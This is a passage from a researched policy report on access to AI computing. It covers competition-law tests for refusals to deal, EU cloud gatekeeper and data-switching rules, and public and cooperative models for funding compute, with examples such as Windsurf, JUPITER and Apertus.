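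An auditor would test for equal quality by sending identical requests through the provider's own app and through the interface that developers use, at the same time of day and over several months. The results will never match exactly, since the app may have its own search tools or stored answers. Besanson would tolerate a small gap for that reason, and also because a company may invest less in its model and its app if it can't benefit from combining them.

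The proposal also covers models that a company withholds from most customers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about a dozen partners, including Google and Microsoft, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws. Withholding a model can protect the public, but it can also handicap competitors. Besanson would allow it if the company publishes its reasons, admits everyone with a comparable need and sets out the conditions for wider release. Besanson says Anthropic met these requirements at the time.

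### Policies that can backfire

Rules that help developers don't always help their customers. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models a provider that has no app of its own and so has no reason to sabotage the firms it supplies. Two competing firms, such as makers of legal assistants, pay the provider to fine-tune its model on their data, then pay again each time a customer uses the result. Fine-tuning with more data makes the product better, but the firms have more data to clean and the provider has to supply more computing.

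In this model, more intense price competition between the two firms lowers their prices. They then gain less from improving their products, so they tend to fine-tune less. Customers are worse off if the drop in quality matters more to them than the drop in price. For example, a subscription that becomes $2 cheaper but is worth $3 less to its users leaves them $1 worse off. The provider can partly offset this by charging less for fine-tuning.

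| Policy | Effect on customers | Effect on the two firms | Effect on the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| More price competition between the firms | Gain if computing or data preparation is expensive, lose if both are cheap | Profits can rise | Profits can fall or rise |
| More quality competition between the firms | Always gain | Profits fall | Profits rise |
| Subsidy for the provider's computing | Always gain, but by more than the public cost only if computing and data preparation are cheap and the subsidy is not too large | Profits can rise | Profits can rise |

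Qian and colleagues find that as computing gets cheaper, measures to increase price competition may stop working, while subsidies may start to pay for themselves. Several Chinese cities already offer such subsidies, and Shenzhen covers up to half of some companies' computing costs. But Qian and colleagues' model includes only one provider. If the two firms could threaten to switch to another provider, they might get cheaper fine-tuning without any government policy.

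### Essential facilities in American law

American courts developed the idea of an essential facility in cases about railways, electricity and telephones. In a 1983 case against AT&T, an appeals court held that a plaintiff must prove four things: a monopolist controls the facility, a competitor can't reasonably duplicate it, the monopolist has refused access, and providing access was feasible.

The Supreme Court made such claims much harder to win in 2004. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required local telephone companies to share their networks, including individual parts of them, with new competitors, as the Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004) explains. After competitors complained that Verizon was not filling their orders in New York, it paid them and the government $13 million. Trinko, a New York law firm that bought local service from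 AT&T, then sued Verizon under antitrust law. It alleged that Verizon had discriminated against AT&T to protect its local monopoly, according to Mondaq's *US Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Trinko Decision*.

In Verizon v. Trinko (2004), the Supreme Court rejected an antitrust claim that Verizon had failed to give rivals adequate access to its network. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that forced sharing can discourage both the monopolist and its rivals from investing, and that judges are badly placed to set the price and terms. The Court had never endorsed the essential facilities doctrine and declined to decide whether it was valid, but said it serves no purpose where a regulator can already order access. A law requiring cloud companies to serve their rivals might therefore weaken any antitrust claim over a refusal to do so.

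*Deconstructing Trinko* (2024) criticises the Court for deferring to monopolists' choices about whom to deal with. One narrow exception remains from a 1985 case about ski resorts in Aspen, Colorado. For years, the owner of three mountains had sold a joint ticket with the owner of a fourth. It then stopped, and refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at full retail price. The Court later took this as a sign that the company was giving up profit to harm a competitor. An AI provider that cut off a long-standing customer willing to pay the list price would run a similar legal risk, but only if it had monopoly power.

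### From Bronner to Android Auto

The European rule comes from a newspaper dispute. Oscar Bronner published an Austrian daily with about 3.6% of national circulation and wanted to use the home-delivery network of Mediaprint, a much larger publisher. In 1998 the European Court of Justice held that a refusal like Mediaprint's is illegal only if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the rival, has no objective justification, and concerns something indispensable to the rival's business. Mediaprint's network was not indispensable, because Bronner could distribute his paper by post and through shops and kiosks.

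The judges added that Bronner had to show that a second network would be uneconomic even for a publisher with a circulation like Mediaprint's, not just that his own newspaper was too small to pay for one. A start-up that can't afford a data centre would face the same problem in a case against Microsoft. xAI built its first large data centre in about four months in 2024, so a court could hardly conclude that nobody else can build one.

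A case about an app for charging electric cars has since relaxed the test for digital platforms. In 2018 the energy company Enel launched JuicePass, an Italian app for finding and reserving charging stations. It asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, which displays phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, at first because it had templates only for media and messaging apps, and later because of security concerns and the work of creating a new template. The Italian competition authority fined Google more than €102 million, and Google appealed.

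The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) held that a platform owner's refusal to give an app access can be an abuse even if the app can survive without the platform and has kept growing. It is enough that the owner built the platform for other companies to use as well and that access would make the app more attractive. Google could justify its refusal by showing that the template needed for access would endanger the platform's security or was technically impossible. Otherwise it had to develop one within a reasonable time, for which it could charge an appropriate fee.

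The law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2025) says the strict conditions from *Bronner* no longer apply to platforms that are open in this sense. Cloud services and the interfaces developers use to reach AI models look open, since their owners designed them for outside customers. But a duty to serve rivals also requires the owner to be dominant. European authorities rarely find dominance below a 40% share, and Amazon has about 30% of the European cloud market and Microsoft 25%, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*. Google could also add JuicePass to Android Auto without removing another app, because Android Auto is software, but a cloud company with no spare chips can't add a new customer so easily.

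### How Windsurf lost access to Claude

Neither legal test would have done much to help Windsurf, a start-up whose programming tool relied heavily on Anthropic's models. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He added that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for customers who would stay. Windsurf had to look for capacity elsewhere and let users connect their own Anthropic accounts.

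Anthropic had another possible motive, because it had launched its own programming tool, Claude Code, a month earlier. Any of these reasons would have led to the same decision, so an outsider can't easily tell foreclosure from ordinary business. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf then fell through. After Windsurf made a deal with Google, another start-up bought what remained of the company, and Anthropic restored access.

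Under American law, Windsurf could have pointed to its earlier dealings with Anthropic, as the plaintiff did in the Aspen case. But Anthropic was not a monopolist. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, whose figures Besanson cites, estimated that Anthropic had 32% of business use of AI models through APIs in mid-2025, against 25% for OpenAI and 20% for Google. Customers could switch to either rival, although many programmers preferred Claude. Only a rule that applied without proof of monopoly or dominance would have protected Windsurf.

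### Treating cloud companies like railways

Legislators have imposed such duties on railways, electricity companies and telephone networks, which are often called common carriers. Narechania and Sitaraman want to adapt these rules for AI. Their strongest proposal would bar cloud companies from also selling models or apps. Their precedent is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which stopped American railways from carrying most goods in which they had an interest. A railway that owned no coal mine had no reason to give one mine better service than another.

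They prefer separation because officials can easily see whether a company is in a forbidden line of business. It is harder to check whether the company treats all its customers equally, and those customers may be afraid to complain. Besanson regards separation as a last resort because it would lose the savings from running the businesses together. Google, for example, designs its chips and models to suit each other.

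Separation would also affect companies unevenly. Google would have to give up either Google DeepMind or its cloud business. Amazon and Microsoft would have to give up their own models, and a strict law might also make them sell their stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta, which has no cloud business, could keep both its models and its data centres. OpenAI could still sell access to its models while running ChatGPT, so Windsurf's problem would remain unless the law also separated models from apps.

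A separated cloud company could still favour some customers over others, so Narechania and Sitaraman would add a duty to serve everyone on equal terms. Each company would publish its prices and charge every customer the same, as railways and telephone companies once did. This would end the large private discounts that Anthropic and OpenAI have received from their partners. It might also help the cloud companies keep prices high, because each could see at once if another undercut it. Prices of ready-mixed concrete in Denmark rose by 15–20% within a year after the competition authority began publishing them in 1993, as Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard showed in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997).

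If published prices stayed too high, a regulator could set them. It would normally allow the company to recover its costs plus a reasonable return, but to calculate the yearly cost of an AI data centre, it would have to guess how long the chips will last. If it expected them to last a long time, it could set a price that left the owner with a loss, and companies would stop building. If it expected them to last only three years, it could allow a price about 50% higher than Epoch AI's main cost estimate would justify.

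Interoperability rules would make it easier to leave a provider. American telephone companies had to connect calls to one another's customers and let people keep their numbers when they switched. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest an equivalent for AI, a common interface that would let a developer move an app from an OpenAI model to a Google one with little rewriting. Many developers already use software that does part of this. It can't make the models behave alike, so a developer who has spent months testing instructions on one model would still have to retest them on the other.

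Another proposal would require competitors to improve a shared model through federated learning. Each company would train a copy of the model on its own data and send back only the changes to the parameters, so every company would benefit from the others' data without seeing it. But they would then all depend on the same model, and someone would have to decide how to train it.

### Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers

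The European Union is closest to imposing duties on cloud companies without first proving an abuse. In November 2025 it opened three investigations under the Digital Markets Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services under the Digital Markets* (2025). It opened two to decide whether to designate Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure as gatekeepers, and the third to assess whether the act's duties suit cloud computing.

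A service normally becomes a gatekeeper if its owner is large enough and the service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business customers a year in the EU. AWS and Azure fall short of the act's thresholds, which suit consumer services such as social networks better than services sold to businesses. The Commission can still designate a service after an investigation, and in June 2026 it reached the preliminary view that it should designate both. It cited their size, their long-standing lead and the cost of switching. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) also describes their AI tools and partnerships as a "decisive factor" in customers' choice of cloud.

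Amazon replied that the Commission had disregarded the breadth of cloud services available in Europe and that the EU's Data Act already regulates them, according to Foo's *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech “gatekeeper” rules*. Microsoft complained that the Commission was ignoring the growing power of Google Cloud and Gemini. Microsoft has a point about AI, because although Google's cloud business is the smallest of the three, Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and these designations would not require it to share any.

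The final decision was still pending in early December 2026 (Pritchard, 2026, *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*). CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* cites two people with knowledge of the matter who expected it within weeks. They said AWS and Azure would face new conditions on top of the existing duties, but gave no details. The companies would then have six months to comply. Breaking the rules can cost a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide turnover (Maruccia, *European Commission moves to designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers*).

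The existing duties would give AI developers some protection. A gatekeeper may not use its business customers' confidential data to compete with them, which addresses one of the risks FTC staff identified in the American partnerships. It must also let customers take their data elsewhere. But the act's general duty to offer fair, non-discriminatory access covers app stores, search engines and social networks, not cloud services. So Amazon could become a gatekeeper and still give its scarcest chips to whichever developer it chose.

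The third investigation could change this. It covers obstacles to combining different clouds, restrictions on customers' access to data, bundling and one-sided contracts. The Commission has until about May 2027 to report and can then update the duties for cloud services without a new law, according to PPC Land's *EU opens cloud gatekeeper probes for Amazon and Microsoft*. Tech Policy Press' *Cloud Services Face Scrutiny Under the Digital Markets Act* reports that the campaign group ARTICLE 19 wants the EU to go further and add AI services to the act.

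### Rules for switching cloud provider

The Data Act, which Amazon considers sufficient, has applied since September 2025 to cloud companies of every size. Providers can require no more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave, and they normally have 30 days to complete the move. Providers of basic computing and storage must help customers get comparable results from their new provider. Other providers must offer open interfaces and let customers export their data in a common format. From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching, including for transferring data out.

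The ban on transfer fees will help ordinary businesses more than AI laboratories. At 5 cents a gigabyte, a company with 5 petabytes of records would save $250,000. Moving Moonshot's Kimi K3, which is 1.56 terabytes, would cost only $78, and moving 15 trillion tokens of training text, at about 4 bytes each, would cost about $3,000. Laboratories usually stay with a cloud provider because of a long contract, a discount, or software their engineers have written for one type of chip. A provider can still charge customers for ending a fixed-term contract early, and a laboratory that leaves has to find another company with enough chips.

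The CMA studied the British cloud market for almost two years and reported in July 2025. It found that AWS and Microsoft each had between 30 and 40% of British spending on basic cloud infrastructure. It also found that fewer than 1% of customers switched each year, partly because of transfer fees and technical differences between clouds. Customers had described the technical differences as a major obstacle in earlier research for the CMA, which Narechania and Sitaraman cite.

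The CMA also found that Microsoft overcharged its rivals for an input. Many businesses run Microsoft software such as Windows Server on rented machines. Microsoft charged Amazon and Google more for the right to offer some of this software than it charged customers who ran it on Microsoft's own cloud, Azure, which made the competing clouds less attractive. The CMA did not order any changes. It recommended using newer powers that let it designate a powerful company and write rules for it, but by October 2026 its concerns about Microsoft's business software had not led to any such rules.

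### Equal access when chips are scarce

A duty to serve everyone is simplest when the supplier can always produce more, because during a shortage somebody has to decide who goes without. Narechania and Sitaraman would require chip designers and manufacturers to serve customers equally until supply improves, but "equally" could mean several things.

Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 chips to allocate. Its own laboratory wants 80,000, a large outside laboratory wants 80,000, and ten start-ups want 4,000 each, for a total of 200,000.

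| Rule | Own laboratory | Large outside laboratory | Each start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the same fraction of what they request | 40,000 | 40,000 | 2,000 |
| The same rule, after the outside laboratory doubles its request | 28,600 | 57,100 | 1,430 |
| Everyone gets an equal share, up to the amount they request | 30,000 | 30,000 | 4,000 |

The first rule rewards exaggeration, as the second row shows. Equal shares give the start-ups everything they want, but a laboratory could create ten subsidiaries and claim ten shares. An auction would be harder to manipulate, but the two laboratories would probably outbid every start-up. Serving customers in the order they applied would favour those that signed long contracts years ago. Nvidia's seemingly neutral practice of giving priority to customers who can use its chips soon also favours companies that already have buildings and electricity.

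Requiring a cloud company to charge its own laboratory the same price as everyone else would not necessarily make the laboratory use fewer chips. If Google charges Google DeepMind $3 for an hour on a chip, the money stays inside the parent company. Google does lose the $3 an outside customer would have paid, but that loss will restrain it only if it cares more about this year's rental income than about having the best model.

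Shortages also make discrimination hard to prove. In early 2026 developers complained that Claude Opus 4.6 had got worse, and some suspected Anthropic of moving its computing power to newer models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson points out that a provider that had locked in its customers and then reduced quality would draw the same complaints as one that was short of chips or facing different kinds of requests. Regulators could tell these causes apart only through repeated audits with records of the provider's capacity, so an access law would have to give them those records.

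### What a right to rent is worth

Even a perfectly enforced right to rent chips on equal terms helps only developers who can pay. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 chip can perform roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations in an hour, so the run would need about 350 million chip-hours, which would cost about $700 million at $2 an hour. If an access law saved a new developer 25%, the developer would still need more than $500 million for the run, and several times as much again for the experiments that precede it.

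The same right would be more useful to smaller projects. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run the size of Covenant-72B's would cost around $700,000 in a data centre, and keeping 64 chips running for a year to serve a large open-weight model would cost about $1.1 million. Many start-ups can raise that much. Their main danger is that a cloud company has no chips to spare or prefers its own partners.

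At the frontier, companies with money but no favoured supplier are the most likely to benefit. Mistral, which raised €1.7 billion in 2025, could use a right to the terms Anthropic gets from Amazon. A university or cooperative with a $5 million budget could rent about 2.5 million chip-hours on the same chips at the same price, less than 1% of what the Grok 4 run would need.

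## Publicly funded compute

A university that can't afford to rent many chips may get free or cheap time on them through a government scheme. The United States, the European Union, Britain and India run such schemes, and California has passed a law to plan one. The largest public machine in these schemes so far has about 1/46 of the computing power of the largest private site.

### Who pays and who owns the machines

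In Britain the state pays for the computers and universities run them. The country's AI Research Resource consists mainly of Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips and cost £225 million, and Dawn in Cambridge, which has 1,024 Intel chips.

The EU's "AI factories" are supercomputing centres with staff who help companies use them. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which pools money from the EU and participating countries, pays for the machines together with the host country. The largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, cost about €500 million including six years of operation, and the EU paid half. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) lists 12 supercomputers as deployed but the 19 AI factories as still being implemented.

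India's government pays up to 40% of an approved user's bill for computing on chips held by private cloud companies. In *AI Markets and Competition in India*, Malik, Jain and colleagues describe the IndiaAI Mission, the wider programme that includes this subsidy, as part of a push for technological sovereignty. By late 2025 the companies had offered about 38,000 chips of several makes, at an average price to users of roughly ₹65 (well under a dollar) an hour.

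The American scheme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), began as a pilot in January 2024. The National Science Foundation (NSF) combines time on existing federal supercomputers with donations from companies, including $30 million in computing and software from Nvidia and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. The pilot has supported more than 800 projects, and NSF is setting up an operations centre in San Diego, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. In 2023, a federal task force proposed a budget of $2.6 billion over six years, but Congress has not made NAIRR permanent.

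NSF has also announced $100 million for up to ten regional hubs. Most of the chips will have to come from states, universities, donors and companies, because the federal money is for coordination, training and teaching.

California's CalCompute has no chips. A September 2025 state law provides for a group of academics, union representatives, consumer advocates and technical experts to design the public cloud and report by 1 January 2027, but even the design work depends on the legislature funding it.

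| Scheme | Owner of the machines | Running | Public money | Users | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (US) | Federal centres, universities, companies | A shared pool with no single chip count | Existing agency budgets | More than 800 projects | $100 million for regional hubs |
| AI factories (EU) | EuroHPC JU and host countries | JUPITER, about 24,000 chips, and smaller machines | About €500 million for JUPITER | Researchers and small firms free, larger firms pay | Upgrades and new machines |
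| Gigafactories (EU) | Private consortia | Nothing | €1 billion from the EU, at least matched by states | None yet | Up to seven sites |
| AI Research Resource (UK) | Publicly funded universities | About 6,500 chips | £225 million for Isambard-AI | More than 350 projects on Dawn by early 2026 | Twentyfold expansion by 2030 |
| IndiaAI pool | Private cloud companies | About 38,000 chips | About ₹46 billion over five years | 12 teams building large models, and smaller users | 20,000 more chips |
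| CalCompute | Undecided | Nothing | None for machines | None | A design report |

### How users get hours

The AI factories offer companies three kinds of access. "Playground" access gives beginners a small amount of time within two working days. "Fast Lane" offers up to 50,000 chip-hours for at most three months, first come, first served, with approval in four working days, according to EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*. Companies that want more must submit a proposal for evaluation at set dates. Small companies pay nothing if they use the time for innovation, and other industrial users can pay by the hour, according to LUMI's *Access calls for AI Factories*.

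A Fast Lane allowance is enough to run about 23 chips continuously for three months. At $2 per chip-hour, it would be worth about $100,000, which is useful to a start-up that wants to adapt an existing model.

Publicly funded compute sometimes comes with conditions. In 2024 the EU divided 8 million chip-hours among four companies that won a competition, and asked them either to release their models under an open licence for non-commercial use or to publish their findings. In India, users mainly have to pay the part of the cost that the government doesn't cover. The start-up Sarvam AI received 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months, or about 18 million chip-hours if they ran the whole time, and published a model with 105 billion parameters in early 2026.

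When compute hours are free, applicants have little reason to ask for less than the maximum, a problem that charging for hours would solve. A review panel can turn down wasteful projects, but it may favour established researchers and takes longer than first come, first served allocation, which rewards whoever hears about the scheme early.

### Europe's gigafactories

The EU's next step is much larger and gives the public a weaker claim on the machines. Private consortia will build and own up to seven "AI gigafactories", at an estimated €4–5 billion or more each, and public authorities will promise in advance to buy some of the computing time. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divides the sites into two sizes:

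| | Medium (up to four sites) | Large (up to three sites) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum capacity in phase 1, in H100 equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum capacity in phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site in phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money per site in phase 2, at most | €400 million | €800 million |

The EU's share can't exceed 17% of what the consortium spends on computing equipment, and member states must at least match it. If a large site cost €4.5 billion, including €3 billion for equipment, the EU could pay up to €510 million. If the states paid the same amount, together they would cover about a third of the equipment cost but less than a quarter of the site's total cost.

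In phase 1, a large gigafactory would receive at least €400 million from public buyers over five years. At an illustrative price of €2 per chip-hour, €400 million would buy 200 million chip-hours, enough to run about 4,600 chips continuously for five years. The public would have roughly 11% of the minimum capacity, and the consortium would sell the rest.

The EU first set a deadline of 12 November 2026 for AI gigafactory bids, then moved it to 3 December after receiving none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of bids three weeks before the original deadline is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because bidders for large contracts often wait until the last few days. In early November the EU moved the deadline for medium sites again, to 4 February 2027, but kept 3 December for large ones, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call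 for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, called the delay very regrettable but said member states had asked for time to arrange funding and contracts. ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) reports that she hopes projects can start within a year. After signing a contract, a consortium has up to 18 months to open its site, so the first gigafactories may not run before 2028.

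Some likely bidders doubt that the business will be profitable. In November Deutsche Telekom was considering a bid but was still wary of the economics, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*. Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, citing another outlet's interviews, reports that participants worry most about demand, because very few European companies want to rent chips to train their own models. Participants also point out that four-fifths of the promised EU money depends on a budget that governments have not yet agreed on.

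### JUPITER beside Colossus 2

JUPITER has the computing power of about 24,000 H100 chips. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has the power of 1.1 million and Amazon's New Carlisle site for Anthropic has that of 818,000, according to Epoch AI estimates in Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*. That makes Colossus 2 about 46 times as powerful as JUPITER, and New Carlisle about 34 times.

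The ratio is smaller when measured in physical chips. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* reports that Musk put Colossus 2 at 550,000 chips in September, about 23 times as many as JUPITER has. Most of those chips are newer and more powerful than JUPITER's, so computing power is a better guide to what the two sites can train.

India's pool has more chips than JUPITER, but they belong to several companies in different places, and many are less powerful. The pool can serve thousands of small users well, but for one large training run, the size of the largest group of connected chips matters more than the total number.

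The gigafactories would narrow the gap but not close it. At their minimum sizes, all seven together would equal 220,000 H100s in phase 1, a fifth of what Colossus 2 has today, and 600,000 in phase 2, just over half. Kiplinger lists a single planned OpenAI site in New Mexico at the equivalent of 5.1 million H100s by 2030.

### Apertus, a model from public machines

Apertus is the best example of what a public computer can produce. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025. They trained two versions of the model, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on Alps, a publicly owned machine in Lugano with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips.

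The larger version of Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the 6.7 × 10²⁴ that the project reported. The team used up to 4,096 chips at once and about 6 million chip-hours in total, worth about $12 million at $2 an hour. Those chip-hours equal 120 Fast Lane allowances. Apertus took about fourteen times as many operations as the volunteer-run Covenant-72B, and Grok 4 took about 75 times as many as Apertus.

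Most open-weight developers publish only the finished parameters. The Apertus team also released its training code, the methods for rebuilding its data set and copies of the model from different stages of training, so other researchers can check how the model learned. The team excluded from the training data websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect their pages, and applied those requests to older copies of the pages too. About 40% of the text was in languages other than English.

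*Apertus: Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, the project's own report, gives the 70-billion-parameter base model an average score of about 67% on a set of general language tests. Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size, released in July 2024, scored almost as high, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored about two points higher than Apertus. Apertus was much weaker at mathematics and programming than the best models of late 2025, partly because the team had not yet trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check.

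For this one model, public institutions owned the machines, decided what to train and let everyone use the result. The model was about a year behind Meta's models in general language ability, and further behind the leading laboratories' models in the skills companies now pay most for.

### Why open weights and public compute need each other

Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that governments can make things worse by adopting public compute or open weights without the other. A public body that hands out access to closed models becomes a second gatekeeper, in addition to the developer. If developers publish their weights but there is no public compute, only those who own chips can examine the models properly. Lovén proposes linking the two measures, for example by requiring publicly supported projects to release their weights.

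NAIRR gives some support to the first half of the argument. OpenAI offered the NAIRR pilot up to $1 million in credits for its models. A researcher with these credits can send questions to a model but can't inspect its parameters, and OpenAI can withdraw the model at any time. A researcher who runs an open model on a federal supercomputer faces neither limitation.

But public and private gatekeepers have very different kinds of power. A public panel can publish its criteria, and voters can replace the government that appointed it. The panel also usually has no competing product to protect, whereas Anthropic had its own programming tool when it cut off Windsurf. Having several independent centres is safer still, because a project that one rejects can apply to another.

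Whether people need public compute to use an open model depends on the model's size. Anyone with a good home computer can run the small version of Apertus, so its openness is very useful even without public compute. Moonshot's Kimi K3 needs about 64 data-centre chips, which few universities can spare, and retraining a model that size takes even more.

A start-up that has to publish its model's weights may find it harder to raise money, and the most promising companies might choose private chips instead. Governments could reserve the condition for large grants and let a small firm keep what it makes with 50,000 free hours of computing. Lovén's article is an opinion piece that doesn't test any of these arrangements, and the schemes are too new to have settled the matter.

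### The same suppliers and customers

Governments that own supercomputers still depend on the companies that supply them. JUPITER, Isambard-AI and Alps all use Nvidia chips. According to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*, the EU has signed letters of intent for the gigafactories with three American companies, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, after a trade deal with the United States. The EU encourages but doesn't require bidders to use European chips, though it expects them to have European-controlled software working within four years of opening.

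The large cloud companies may also become the gigafactories' main customers. The tender lets these companies rent capacity and resell services on it without meeting all the sovereignty rules that cover the rest of the site. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the companies with enough demand to make such sites profitable are probably the ones Europe wants to depend on less.

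The tender contains some protections. European owners must control the company that leads each consortium, a public body must approve major changes of ownership, and checks on users also cover the hyperscalers' capacity. Bidders must also plan to widen their customer base. These rules could keep a site under European law even if Microsoft rented most of it, but Microsoft would still decide what to run on the chips it rented.

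### Building the frontier or studying it

If JUPITER did nothing else, it would need about 20 months to perform as many operations as Grok 4's training took. A large gigafactory at its full minimum size could do it in about five months, so Europe could in principle own a machine capable of training a 2025 frontier model, although the site would open several years after Grok 4. The gigafactory would also have to stop serving all its other customers for those five months, and the consortium only has to make its best efforts to give public users one large, undivided block of time.

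Money is the larger obstacle. The EU and its member states plan to spend up to €10 billion on all seven gigafactories over many years, not much more than Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026. Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, said the agency would be "priced out" of the very highest end and would aim one level down, according to FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*. She added that researchers still have to be within "shooting distance" of the frontier to show that a new idea would work at full scale.

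Public compute can do more for people who study and adapt existing models. Marciniak warns that researchers without industrial-scale machines can't reproduce or challenge companies' claims about their systems, and that cloud credits can steer universities towards topics that suit the donor. NAIRR makes such checks easier, but it may also add to donors' influence over research because it relies on corporate gifts.

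The public machines are already large enough to be useful for this work. A Fast Lane allowance would let a small team run Kimi K3 on 64 chips for about a month, long enough to test it for security flaws or measure how well it handles Estonian. JUPITER could in theory run more than 300 such copies at once.

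## Cooperative ownership and the laws that encourage it

Members of a cooperative own the enterprise, so they keep a claim on it, unlike a research team that has used up its free hours on a public supercomputer. They also share any surplus according to how much they bought, sold or worked. Farmers, electricity customers and factory workers have built large cooperatives, often with help from the law. In the United States and Italy, that help has included an antitrust exemption, a tax rule, cheap loans and public money for worker buyouts.

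### Letting farmers sell together

A thousand dairy farms that sell separately to one bottling company have little bargaining power, but if they agree on a price, they look like a cartel and risk breaking the Sherman Act. The Capper-Volstead Act of 1922 lets farmers process and sell their produce together through an association that works for their mutual benefit.

The act's text, published by GovInfo, requires the association either to limit each member to one vote, whatever the member has invested, or to pay dividends of no more than 8% a year on its shares. The association also can't handle more produce from nonmembers than from members, measured by value. In 1967 the Supreme Court denied the exemption to Sunkist, the citrus cooperative, because some of its members packed fruit but grew none.

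American writers or drivers who want to sell their data to AI companies at a common price have no antitrust exemption like the one the Capper-Volstead Act gives farmers. Songwriters license their music jointly through ASCAP, which has operated under a consent decree since 1941. It must license any broadcaster that asks, at a fee a judge can set. A data cooperative could accept similar terms, but it could then no longer refuse to sell, which is its strongest threat. Even farmers may not be free to withhold supply, since a federal judge in Idaho said in 2011 that Capper-Volstead did not protect potato growers who had agreed to plant less.

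### Taxing the members instead

An ordinary American company pays 21% tax on its profit, and its shareholders pay tax again on their dividends. A cooperative can deduct the surplus it returns to members in proportion to how much business they do with it, so only the members pay tax on that money. Out of $100 of company profit, a shareholder who pays 15% tax on dividends keeps about $67. If a cooperative returns $100 of surplus to a farmer in the 22% bracket, the farmer keeps $78.

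The cooperative must pay at least 20% of this refund in cash and can hold the rest as capital in the member's name. Many cooperatives raise most of their own capital this way, but it is slow, and a new cooperative has no surplus to hold back. The method can also annoy members, since a farmer who receives only $20 of the $100 in cash still owes $22 in tax.

American law exempts electric cooperatives from income tax if at least 85% of their income comes from members. A compute cooperative under the same rule would lose its exemption if it earned 20% of its income by renting chips to outsiders.

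Italy uses tax breaks to discourage members of cooperatives from selling them. A cooperative must put at least 30% of each year's profit into a reserve that its members can never divide among themselves, and much of that money is tax-free. If the cooperative closes, the reserve goes to a fund that supports other cooperatives. Members therefore have much less to gain from a sale, which partly answers Belloc's worry that new owners would soon sell to a few rich buyers.

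### How farmers paid for power lines

Rural electrification is the closest precedent for joint ownership of data centres, because people with little money came to own expensive infrastructure. In 1930 nearly nine in ten nonfarm homes in America had electricity, but only about one in ten farms did, according to Econ Focus' *Electrifying Rural America* (2020). Private utilities expected rural lines to cost as much as $2,000 a mile and doubted that farmers would use enough power to cover that. The country had only 33 electric cooperatives.

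President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) in 1935 and gave it $100 million. The utilities offered to take all of it. Morris Cooke, the agency's first head, turned them down and made his first four loans to three cooperatives and a municipality. According to the REA's *Rural Lines—USA*, the Rural Electrification Act of 1936 then gave non-profit borrowers preference and 25 years to repay. These borrowers paid 2–3% interest.

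Most states had no law under which an electric cooperative could form, so the agency's lawyers wrote a model law in 1937. By 1940, 23 states had authorised electric cooperatives. The model law exempted cooperatives from state utility regulators, on the theory that customers who own their supplier can regulate it themselves.

Each member paid $5 to join, which was a lot for a farm family in the Depression. Organisers in South Carolina sometimes accepted $2 and a promise of the other $3. Farmers also feared losing their land if the cooperative failed, until officials assured them that only the electrical equipment secured the loan.

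The agency was likely to approve a line if organisers could sign up three members per mile. By the end of the 1930s its engineers had cut the average cost to less than $825 a mile by spacing the poles farther apart, using simpler wiring and buying materials in bulk. With three members per mile, each had to cover about $275, or $14 a year over 25 years at 2% interest. At the utilities' price of $2,000 a mile, each would have paid $34 a year.

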